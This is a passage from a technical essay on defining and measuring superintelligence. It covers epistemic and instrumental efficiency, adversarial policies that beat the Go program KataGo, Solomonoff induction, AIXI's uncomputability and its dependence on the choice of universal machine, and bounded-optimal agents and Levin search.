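A gap that large between models with almost equal index scores counts against the idea of one general capability. Hong and colleagues suggest a likely reason in their October article. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and models do better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that need judgement. Two models could be equally good at clearly defined tasks and still differ a lot on those that need judgement. Epoch's tasks are few and come from a single organisation, so some of the gap may be due to luck, or to one model's work suiting Epoch's preferences better.

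Hand grading avoids the bias towards easily marked tasks, but it still has a ceiling. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the AI, so an AI far better than Epoch's staff would score the same as a good employee. Epoch has already dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

Using the strongest AI systems as graders instead looks unreliable for now, because Hong also found that models ranked their own output above better work by people.

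### No better plan

Yudkowsky has proposed a standard that needs no scores. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent "efficient" relative to a group of people if it never makes an error that they can systematically predict. Efficiency is also always relative to a domain, and it can be epistemic or instrumental.

An epistemically efficient agent can make wrong estimates, but people can't tell beforehand whether they will be too high or too low. For example, we shouldn't expect a superintelligence to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if we had good reason to think its estimate would be 10% too high, it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate.

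An agent is instrumentally efficient if the plan it chooses serves its own goals, on average, at least as well as any plan people can think of. Arbital uses the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose somebody predicts that it will follow plan X, and we think plan Y would produce more paperclips. If the machine is efficient, either it won't choose X, or Y has a flaw we missed, or X is better than it looks.

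Whether a system counts as efficient depends heavily on the people it is compared with. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, because any move that looks like a blunder to that player is almost certainly a good one. But when Yudkowsky wrote the entry, a grandmaster with hours to think might still have improved on some of the best programs' moves. Companies fall well short of the standard, since a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom outsiders had long considered a bad choice.

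Arbital calls an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain "almost surely superintelligent". But efficiency differs from both parts of the definition. An efficient agent has to do at least as well as the best human plan, so the margin m can be zero. A perfect tic-tac-toe player, for example, is efficient without being far above anybody. An efficient agent also doesn't have to come near B(C), because there may be much better plans that no human would ever think of.

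A commenter on the Arbital page objects on more practical grounds that most discussions of superintelligence concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and that neither their economic value nor their danger changes suddenly when they become smarter in every way. The reply partly concedes this and says that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do. It defends the concept mainly as an answer to anyone who expects a very capable machine to overlook something a person can see in five minutes.

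### Why failed attempts prove little

One better plan is enough to refute a claim that a system is efficient, but no number of failed attempts to find one can prove it. Failed attempts cannot prove a claim about every human baseline either.

Yudkowsky's main analogy is the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices in busy financial markets already reflect what traders know. These prices often turn out to be wrong, but people who believe they can reliably predict 10% moves in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead are almost certainly mistaken. Economists can't prove that no method of predicting such moves exists, but they have a long record of failed attempts. They also have a reason to expect failure, because anyone who found a method would trade on it and so move the prices.

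An apparent refutation can come from luck. Suppose 1,000 people with no skill each guess whether a system's next ten estimates will turn out too high or too low. There is a 62% chance that at least one of them will get all ten right, so a convincing refutation has to work again on fresh cases. Refuting a plan also requires somebody to try the alternative. If a system runs a company and an expert proposes a strategy that seems better, the expert may have missed a flaw, as in the paperclip example. Refutations are clearest in games, where anyone can play the better move and see who wins.

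Another commenter on the page tries to prove that every superintelligence must be efficient. The commenter assumes that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew of, and that it is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. The system would then have already found and removed any bias that people could predict. The second assumption is the weak point, because a system can be much better than people at finding its errors on the whole and still miss one that they can see, as programs that play the board game Go have done.

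### Beating the Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Programs soon became so strong that professionals learned from them. By any test based on matches against people, these programs were far above the human baseline.

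In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by training a second program solely to beat it. The second program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

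The trick was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. A person could see when the program should have rescued its stones and name a better move, so the program wasn't instrumentally efficient relative to humans. It also failed the epistemic standard, because anyone who knew the trick could predict that the program would overestimate its chances in such positions.

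The attacking program beats KataGo, but it is a poor Go player in general, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo, in turn, beats amateurs. No single scale of strength can represent these results, because whichever player ranked highest would lose to one ranked below it. An index like the ECI, which gives each system one number, would not reflect a weakness like KataGo's unless one of its benchmarks happened to test for it.

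Even if the contest was unfair, KataGo's defeats show that it isn't efficient, because an efficient system makes no mistakes that people can predict, however they discovered them. The conditions are a good reason not to call KataGo weak, though. The attacker had a vast number of practice games against an opponent that couldn't learn from its defeats, and a human champion might do badly under the same conditions.

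Defences have helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on positions featuring the trick, training it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the type of neural network it used. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the same encirclement. A tester who had tried only the old attack would have concluded that some of the programs were safe.

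## The ideal reasoner with unlimited compute

With unlimited compute, a machine could play Go perfectly, with no weakness like KataGo's. In most tasks, though, the machine isn't told the rules. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting a nephew as examples of problems that would still seem hard with infinite computation. A machine facing these tasks has to learn from experience how its surroundings behave, and Solomonoff induction and AIXI are proposals for how it should do that with unlimited compute.

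### A vote among all programs

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published a method for estimating how likely each symbol is to come next in a stream of 0s and 1s, given the beginning of the stream. A computer can store weather records, share prices or video as such a stream, so the method applies to many kinds of data.

It relies on a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer if somebody gives it the right program. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and prints an output that it can't change afterwards. The predictor considers every program whose output starts with the data seen so far, whatever the program prints later, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit of length therefore halves the weight. The total weight of the programs that fit the data x is Solomonoff's prior, M(x):

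M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output starts with x

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit the machine has read when it finishes printing x, so that padded copies of the same program are not counted separately. If someone chose each bit of the program by flipping a coin, a particular 10-bit program would come up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and M(x) is the chance that the output would begin with x.

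The predicted probability of a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the weight held by programs that print 1 next. Suppose the data are ten zeros and only three programs fit them.

| Program | Length | Share of the vote | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 10 bits | 98.4% | 0 |
| Print ten 0s, then 1s forever | 16 bits | 1.5% | 1 |
| Print ten 0s, then alternate 1 and 0 | 20 bits | 0.1% | 1 |

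The predictor gives 0 a probability of 98.4%. It discards a program only when the data contradict it. If the next symbol is 1, it discards the program with the most weight, and the 16-bit program then has 94% of the remaining weight.

The weights favour simple explanations, a preference often called Occam's razor. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the formula also favours data that many different programs would produce. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) try to derive the method from general demands on an agent's behaviour, such as rationality and consistency over time, so that they don't have to simply assume the preference for short programs.

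### What it costs not to know the source

One standard measure of a forecaster's error is log loss. If the forecast gave probability p to the symbol that appeared, the loss is −log2(p) bits. In the example above, the loss would be 0.02 bits for a 0 and 5.9 bits for a 1. Even a perfect forecaster loses one bit on every flip of a fair coin, so it is useful to compare a forecaster's loss with that of another who knows exactly how the source of the data works.

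Let μ be the source, which gives the true probability of each next symbol, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. This length is the source's Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, explains that Solomonoff's prior is equivalent to a weighted mixture of all computable sources, in which each source has weight 2^(−K). A sum of positive terms can't be smaller than any one of them, so, as Leike and Hutter (2015) use in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*,

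M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the probabilities into losses:

total loss of Solomonoff's predictor ≤ total loss of the informed rival + K(μ)

Not knowing μ therefore adds at most about K(μ) bits to the predictor's total loss, however long the stream runs. The bound is approximate because it omits a small constant that depends on the details of the definitions.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, roughly the length of 125 typed characters, the total excess is at most about 1,000 bits over an endless stream. That averages 0.001 bits per symbol over the first million symbols and a millionth of a bit per symbol over the first billion. Someone who gives every symbol a probability of one half loses 1,000 bits over the first 1,000 symbols, so until then the bound doesn't guarantee anything better than guessing.

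The bound also limits only the total loss, and a large part of that loss can come late. Suppose a source prints a million 0s and then switches to 1s. If "print 0 forever" takes 10 bits and the true program takes 22, the predictor will lose about 12 bits on symbol 1,000,001, after a million nearly perfect predictions. A long record of success therefore doesn't show that the predictor has learned the source.

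An observer also cannot generally work out K(μ). The length of any program that reproduces the source is an upper limit on K(μ), but by Chaitin's theorem, beyond some length nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. The guarantee also assumes that some program can compute the source's probabilities. Most physicists and computer scientists expect this to be true of any physical process, though Roger Penrose is a well-known dissenter.

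### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from predicting things the reasoner doesn't affect, such as the weather, to cases where the reasoner's actions change the outcome, such as a doctor treating a patient. His *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* introduced the agent now known as AIXI and described a version with limits on time and memory.

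AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Its hypotheses are now programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. As before, it keeps every program that fits its experience and weights it by length. It then picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way. Hutter writes this in one line, where k is the current cycle and m is the last:

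aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the total weight of the programs q that would produce a particular future, and the bracket is the reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from cycle m, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each step.

An example shows how AIXI decides when to experiment. Suppose two programs fit its experience. In both, the left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button always gives 0 in program A and 1 in program B. A is two bits shorter, so it has 80% of the weight. With one press remaining, AIXI chooses left, because the right button is worth only 0.2 on average. With ten presses remaining, pressing left throughout would give a total of 5. Trying the right button first has a 20% chance of leading to a total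 of 10 and an 80% chance of leading to 4.5, since AIXI would switch to left for the other nine presses if the first gave 0. The average is 5.6, so AIXI tries the right button. It doesn't value novelty for its own sake, and explores only when it expects the information to increase its total reward.

### A score for every possible agent

AIXI suggests a way to measure other agents. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that an agent's intelligence is its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Let V(p, ν) be the reward that agent p can expect in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The Legg-Hutter score is then the weighted sum over all computable environments:

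Υ(p) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(p, ν)

An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give full reward and others give none, whatever the agent does.

No agent scores higher than AIXI. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the score is an agent's expected reward under the same weights that AIXI uses to plan. AIXI can still lose in a particular environment, such as one that rewards only agents whose first action is to type a certain 50-digit number. An agent built to type that number will beat AIXI there, but this will add almost nothing to the agent's score. The result therefore shows that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if the weighted average is a good measure of intelligence.

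Genewein and colleagues use the score as background for their definitions of AGI and ASI. Because the score forms a continuum, they don't need an exact threshold for either term, only a significant distance between them. AIXI is the endpoint of the continuum, more generally capable than any ASI and more efficient in its use of data. They don't propose computing anybody's score. They use the score to give some mathematical meaning to the ideas that intelligence can extend far beyond the human level and that it has a maximum.

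They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no facts about the world. If its first experience were a history exam, it would do far worse than a language model that has read much of the internet. A fair test would compare AIXI with the model's architecture and training method, measuring how both perform over a lifetime of learning. To compare AIXI with the trained model itself, one would first have to give AIXI all the model's training data.

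A specialised system may do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark, even with the same data. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set of tasks broadens. An evaluator could restrict the set to tasks people care about, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the guarantees.

### Why no computer can run it

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls uncomputability AIXI's major drawback. More hardware would not solve this problem, which already affects prediction.

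Suppose a program could compute Solomonoff's forecasts. Someone could then write a second program that computes the forecast before each symbol and prints whichever symbol has the lower probability. The predictor would give each printed symbol a probability of at most one half, so it would lose at least one bit per symbol forever. But the second program has a finite length, so by the bound above the predictor's total loss on its output must be finite. This contradiction shows that no program can compute the forecasts.

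A similar argument shows that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, there would be a computable environment that gave no reward as long as the agent acted as AIXI would, and full reward forever once it did anything else. In that environment, AIXI's expected reward for continuing as before would fall until deviating had a higher expected reward. AIXI would then not be choosing the action with the highest expected reward, as its definition requires.

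Ordinary programs can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a definition of the score that gives less weight to later rewards, so rewards after some step k hardly matter. A program could therefore store AIXI's choices for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. Such a program exists because the table is finite, but the table would be impractically large. With two possible observations per step, a 100-step table would need about 10^30 entries.

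In the notation of the two-part definition, B(C), measured by the Legg-Hutter score, therefore approaches AIXI's score as the budget C grows. But no program can fill in such tables for every k, because it would then be computing AIXI, which is incomputable, and knowing that a nearly ideal program exists doesn't give us a way to find it.

### What "from below" means

Genewein and colleagues write that universal AI, meaning AIXI, "can only be approximated from below". In their paper on AIXI's computability, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation". The two statements concern different quantities, so they don't contradict each other.

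Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the easiest case. A computer can run all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits finishes printing x. The total never falls and approaches M(x) from below. A forecast is harder because it is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can go up or down as the two totals rise. Leike and Hutter prove that the forecasts can't in general be approximated from below. They are only "limit computable", meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, without ever indicating how close the latest guess is.

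AIXI's choice of action brings two more difficulties. If two actions are exactly equally good, the estimates of their values may overtake each other forever, so that the program never settles on a recommendation. The second difficulty comes from environments that stop responding. AIXI's original definition, when applied to an endless future, counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives a tiny reward, after which the interaction continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. This choice requires knowing which programs will keep producing output forever, which is harder to determine than whether a program ever stops.

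Leike and Hutter prove that, at least for some universal machines, this original version of AIXI isn't even limit computable. They then change the agent so that it counts every reward it receives, whether or not the history continues, and accepts any plan whose value is within a small tolerance of the best. A program can then handle ties by keeping its current choice until another looks better by a clear margin. The resulting near-optimal agent is limit computable for every universal machine, and the tolerance can shrink towards zero over time.

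*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that if rewards are never negative, a program can approach from below the value that AIXI can expect at the start. The program tries more and more policies and keeps the best value found so far, so its estimates never fall. The paper adds that updating on new data often destroys this property. Estimates of the best next move may therefore change any number of times.

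Neither kind of approximation comes with a way to tell how close it is. If a computable formula gave the running time needed to get within any chosen distance of M(x), a program could use it to compute M(x) to any accuracy. M(x) isn't computable, so no such formula exists. The near-optimal version of AIXI has the same problem for at least some universal machines, because no program can compute it outright, as Leike and Hutter prove.

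The trouble comes from programs that never finish. Suppose that, after a year of running, programs with a total weight of 0.3 have printed x, programs with a total weight of 0.5 have printed something else, and the remaining 0.2 are still running. M(x) must then lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Another year may narrow this range, but it will never shrink to a single value, because some of the weight belongs to programs that will run forever without printing enough to settle whether they print x, and no general method can identify them all.

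More compute still helps in principle. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that are guaranteed to approach AIXI as they run longer, although brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute to improve steadily in intelligence. A developer who found a better agent this way would know that the old one had fallen short of the ideal by at least the size of the improvement, but would have no useful upper limit on how far the new one still fell short.

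### The choice of universal machine

There are infinitely many universal machines, and program lengths depend on which one the theorist picks. A machine could have a one-bit instruction for "print ten 0s, then 1s forever" and need a long program to print 0s forever. On that machine, Solomonoff's predictor would predict a 1 after ten 0s.

For prediction, the standard defence is that the choice of universal machine makes only a limited difference. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through an interpreter, a program of fixed length that translates them. If the interpreter has 500 bits, a source with a 1,000-bit program on one machine needs at most 1,500 bits on the other, and the bound on total loss rises by the same amount. This increase is negligible over a million symbols, but over ten symbols the choice of machine can determine every forecast.

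Neth finds a flaw in combining this defence with the usual reply to uncomputability, which is that computable approximations exist. The ideal predictor, which can't run on any computer, makes the same forecasts in the long run whichever machine is chosen. But Neth shows that two computable approximations don't always come to agree, however much data they see, so the approximations may lack this long-run guarantee.

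The problem is worse for AIXI, because an agent's actions affect what it observes. In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" machine that can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Given a computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, the machine gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If AIXI assigns 99% probability to this environment, deviating is worth at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

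Experience never corrects AIXI's dogmatic belief, because the dogmatic environment and the normal one look identical to an agent that obeys, and AIXI never disobeys to find out which one it is in. In a task that rewards correct predictions of 0s and 1s, a dogmatic AIXI could get only a third of them right forever, while random guessing would get half.

The choice of universal machine can change the ranking of agents just as drastically. An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with the weights of an ordinary universal machine. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under the weights of some universal machine. The endpoint of Genewein and colleagues' continuum is therefore a different agent on each machine, and which of two systems is closer to it can depend on the machine chosen. Leike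 and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees this as a sign of a wider mistake, which is treating software as separate from the hardware that runs it. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so claims about the intelligence of software alone have no objective meaning. Bennett compares this separation to Descartes's separation of mind from body, and proposes describing an intelligent system as part of its environment instead. In this framework, the best learner prefers the rule that constrains behaviour least while still fitting the examples, rather than the rule with the shortest description.

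Bennett derives upper limits on intelligence that he calls objective. They hold for a fixed "abstraction layer", such as one particular computer, and he assumes that every task in that layer is equally likely because, he argues, the environment doesn't favour any goal over another. His proposal makes the dependence on hardware explicit, but somebody still has to specify the layer, and weighting tasks equally is as much a choice as giving simple tasks more weight.

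### Attempts to rule out bad machines

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and a critic could say that a reasonable person would never choose one. But a general definition of "natural" has proved hard to find. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines imitate each other, but the stable set of probabilities over machines that he was looking for does not exist.

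Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. This excludes fewer dogmas than one might hope. With the 1% tolerance in the example above, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the interpreter mainly has to describe the standard machine and the policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description. The proposal also doesn't specify who chooses the standard machine.

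Tor Lattimore's BayesExp instead changes the agent, adding extra exploration to AIXI. In any computable environment, its average performance approaches the best possible from the position it has reached, whichever universal machine it uses. Leike constructs a limit-computable version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). But the guarantee is seriously limited, because an agent can satisfy it by walking into an inescapable trap, where nothing it could do would improve its performance. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

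Genewein and colleagues give the usual answer that interpreters add only a constant to program length, though they accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This could overcome many biases, since a lot of data can outweigh a difference of a few hundred bits in program length. However, a dogma about forbidden actions would remain unless the data included cases of someone taking those actions without being harmed.

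## The best possible use of limited compute

AIXI's definition ignores the time an agent spends thinking. But the world keeps changing while a real agent thinks, and a chess player who finds the perfect move after running out of time still loses. The compute limit B(C) therefore has to describe the best a program can do on an actual machine, counting whatever it loses by being slow.

### Choosing the program instead of the move

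Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* explains why it is hard to define the best decision for an agent with limited compute. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected value, but thinking takes time, so no such agent can exist outside trivial cases. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually finds what would have been the right action when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long to choose a move. In 1971, Good proposed that each decision should take into account the time spent thinking. But working out how best to think about a problem also takes time, often more than solving the problem itself.

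Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by comparing whole programs instead of single decisions. Let M be a machine and E a set of environments, each with a probability, and let V(p, M, E) be the average score of program p when M runs it in those environments. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the one with the highest average score:

p* = argmax V(p, M, E), over all programs p that M can run

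If M performs C operations, the score of p* is the compute limit B(C), and the gap is measured from that limit. Slow programs need no separate penalty, because a program that answers too late already receives the score for a late answer.

Russell and Subramanian's first example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, playing tournament chess against human grandmasters. The memory holds about 67 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. Most of them can't play legal chess, but each has some average score, and because the number of programs is finite, at least one has the highest score. Russell and Subramanian don't identify which one.

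Researchers can find the best program for much simpler machines. Suppose a machine has three ways to choose an action: a quick one that takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 on average, a medium one that takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and a slow one that takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The deadline comes at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine must then use the best answer it has. The slow method alone finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it averages 0.21. The medium method alone finishes half the time and averages 0.25. Running the quick method and then the medium one also averages 0.25, and no other sequence does better. B(C) is therefore 0.25, and a program that uses only the slow method has a gap of 0.04.

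Russell and Subramanian also give a limit on the gap for programs that learn their methods from examples. If each learned method scores within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and the program's estimates of the scores are off by at most 0.005, the gap is at most 0.02 with high probability. The compute part of the definition requires this kind of guarantee. But the limit covers only programs that run methods of one particular kind in sequence, so a different kind of program could still do much better.

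### Measuring the gap in compute

Another way to measure the gap is to ask how much faster a program's machine would have to be for it to match the best program. Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. They would accept any such program "unless k were enormous". Under this looser standard, coding tricks that save a few operations don't matter.

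k is only 4 when a program doesn't know its deadline. Suppose it runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, it has to finish the 8-second run to be sure of doing as well as a program that knew the deadline. The four runs take 15 seconds in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them in 3.75 seconds, within the deadline.

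The two measures can differ widely. Where extra compute hardly improves scores, a program may score within a point of the best one and still need a thousand times more compute to match its score. Anyone who calls a system "close to the limit" should say whether they mean in score or in compute.

### What must be fixed before the gap has a value

| Choice | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tasks and weights | The best program for a test that is mostly chess may be poor at everything else |
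| Machine | If one operation can multiply two whole matrices, programs that rely on matrices gain |
| Program size | A larger program can store answers that a smaller one has to work out |
| Data | A hint or an intermediate result reduces the work left to do |
| Cost of finding the program | A budget that covers only running compute treats years of training as free |

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) settles several of these choices. It defines a system's "grasp" as its performance across a range of work budgets, with a fixed allowance of outside information. The range matters because one chess engine may play better with little computation while another gains more from a large budget. Either could be closer to the limit, depending on C.

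Sunehag also requires a system boundary, which specifies what belongs to the system. Language models often run inside a controller, a program that writes prompts, checks the answers and tries again. The controller's computation counts towards the budget if the controller is part of the system; otherwise, its prompts count as information the system received.

Stored computation raises a similar problem. A chess engine can look up the result of an endgame in a table that took a huge amount of computation to build. Sunehag also mentions a neural network that was trained on the values a chess engine assigned to moves by searching, and that plays strongly without searching itself. Counting only the compute used to run this network makes it look very efficient, because that count leaves out the searches that produced its training data.

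### Why a fixed benchmark makes the limit trivial

On a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions, the compute-optimal system is a lookup table of the answers, because it scores 100% and uses almost no compute. Each answer takes two bits, so the table fits in 2,000 bits, about as much as 250 typed characters. If the questions come in a random order, the program also has to recognise them, which takes a few thousand more bits in total.

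Once C is enough compute to look up an answer, B(C) is 100% and stays there. The gap for any other system is then the percentage of questions it gets wrong. The compute part of the definition becomes a requirement to score nearly 100%, and the amount of compute no longer matters.

Limiting the program's size doesn't solve this. A limit below 2,000 bits would exclude the full table, but it would also exclude every program worth testing. A language model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up 8 trillion bits, enough to store the answers to four billion such benchmarks.

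The same argument applies to any single task whose answer can be written down. If a conjecture has a proof a million characters long, some program prints that proof in roughly a million steps, whether or not any mathematician could find it. If B(C) is a maximum over all possible programs, and the compute needed to find the program doesn't count, then proving the conjecture takes only as much compute as printing the proof.

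### Hidden tasks, fresh tasks and broad tests

Examiners often keep test questions secret because, as Sunehag notes, a model may recall answers from earlier exposure to a test. Secrecy makes a system's score, V(p), more trustworthy, but it has no effect on B(C), because the possible programs still include a lookup table of the correct answers.

Fresh tasks do change B(C) if the examiners compare programs by their expected score over all the tasks they might draw. A table of answers then has to cover the whole pool. For a million questions with four options each, that still takes only 250 kilobytes. But there are nearly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table of their products would be far too big, and a short program for long multiplication would easily score higher than any table that fits. Fresh tasks therefore prevent a table from getting a perfect score when the pool is too large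 for the permitted program size.

Questions about the future are harder. Nobody knows who will win next year's elections, but some program already contains the right list of winners by luck, and simply taking the maximum score would rank it as the best forecaster. To exclude it, the examiners would have to average each program's score over the possible election results, weighted by probability. B(C) would then depend on whose probabilities they used.

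Storing all the answers is hopeless when the set of tasks is very broad, but somebody still has to choose how much weight each task gets. Suppose that only two programs fit on a machine. X scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in law, while Y scores 60 and 85. If mathematics gets 70% of the weight and law 30%, X averages 78 and Y 67.5, so X is at the limit. If the weights are swapped, X averages 62 and Y 77.5, so Y is at the limit and X falls 15.5 points short of it. The Legg-Hutter score supplies weights for all computable environments, but Leike and Hutter showed that these weights depend on the choice of universal machine.

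Another remedy is to also count the compute used to find the program, since the search has to produce the 2,000 bits of answers the program contains. The amount depends on how the search works, and computer scientists have studied how much compute someone would need if they knew nothing about which programs are good.

### Searching through every program

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general search for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the prime factors of a number. The search runs all programs at once, giving each program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the time, and stops as soon as one of them prints a correct answer. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the resulting guarantee. For any program of l bits that solves the problem,

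search time ≤ 2^l · (the program's running time + the time to check its answer)

If a 20-bit program finds and checks the answer in one second, Levin search takes at most 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. If the shortest program that does it in a second has 100 bits, the limit rises to about 4 × 10^22 years. Each extra bit doubles the time, so finding a lookup table by blind search is no longer practical: a 2,000-bit table could take 2^2000 times as long to find as to run. Researchers have still managed, with care, to use Levin search on some difficult machine-learning problems.

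Hutter's own algorithm replaces most of this multiplication with a one-off cost. It starts with a known program for the problem, however slow, and divides its time between three jobs:

- 10% goes on checking all possible proofs one after another, looking for proofs that some other program gives the same answers within a stated time limit.
- 10% goes on calculating these time limits for the particular input.
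- 80% goes on running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on.

Let t(x) be the proven time limit of any such program on the input x. Hutter proves that

running time ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · (the time to calculate t(x)) + c

The numbers d and c don't depend on x. Restarting with doubled allowances can make the computation take up to 4 times as long, and giving this job only 80% of the time raises the factor to 5. For example, the standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes about n^2.81 times a constant. If some unknown method takes only about n² log n operations, and a proof of this exists, Hutter's algorithm will come within a factor of about 5 of it on large enough matrices.

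The difficulty lies in "large enough". If the shortest suitable proof has L bits, c is about 40 · 2^(L+1) · L², up to a constant factor. Even a proof of 1,000 bits (125 characters), far too short for any serious algorithm, would make c around 10^309 steps. Hutter ends by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs, those that win on large enough inputs, typically leads to programs that are slow on problems of practical size. His examples suggest that it does, though he allows that people may have failed to find better programs.

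### AIXItl and the price of an action

AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that Hutter designed to compete with every agent program of at most l bits that uses at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. A program could be selected just because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl accepts only programs for which it finds a proof, up to a set length, that they never overestimate their reward. In every cycle, it runs all the accepted programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

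This takes up to about t · 2^l steps per action. For l = 1,000, 2^l is about 10^301, so even with t = 1 a single action could take 10^301 steps. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could perform 10^20 operations per second, together they would need 10^201 seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A limit of 1,000 bits is also very small for an agent program. The chess computer in the earlier example has room for 67 million.

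During setup, AIXItl also checks every possible proof up to the set length. For proofs of up to 10,000 bits, this takes around 10^3018 steps.

AIXItl's guarantee compares it with programs that use about 2^l times less compute. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, k is about 2^l, which is the kind of enormous factor they wanted to exclude. A program that used all t · 2^l steps well might do far better than AIXItl. The guarantee also doesn't cover good programs whose estimates are too low to justify their choices, or for which no short proof exists.

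### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, even if we ignore constant factors. For any program that solves such a problem, there is another that is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs, so the sequence of faster programs never ends. "Much faster" can mean an exponential saving, such as 20 steps instead of a million. Hutter's algorithm doesn't contradict this, because its speed guarantee covers only programs that have proofs of their correctness and running time.

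Blum's theorem is also compatible with the existence of B(C). The faster programs in his sequence get longer, and each may overtake the one before only on very large inputs. When program size and compute budget are fixed, there are finitely many programs to compare, so one of them must have the highest score, as in the chess example.

The theorem implies that, on Blum's problems, no program stays within a constant factor of the best running time as the inputs grow. A system could be close to optimal on today's budget and fall far behind on a budget a thousand times larger, even if it used the extra compute. Any claim that a system meets the compute part of the definition therefore applies only to a stated budget.

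### Does the unbounded ideal matter?

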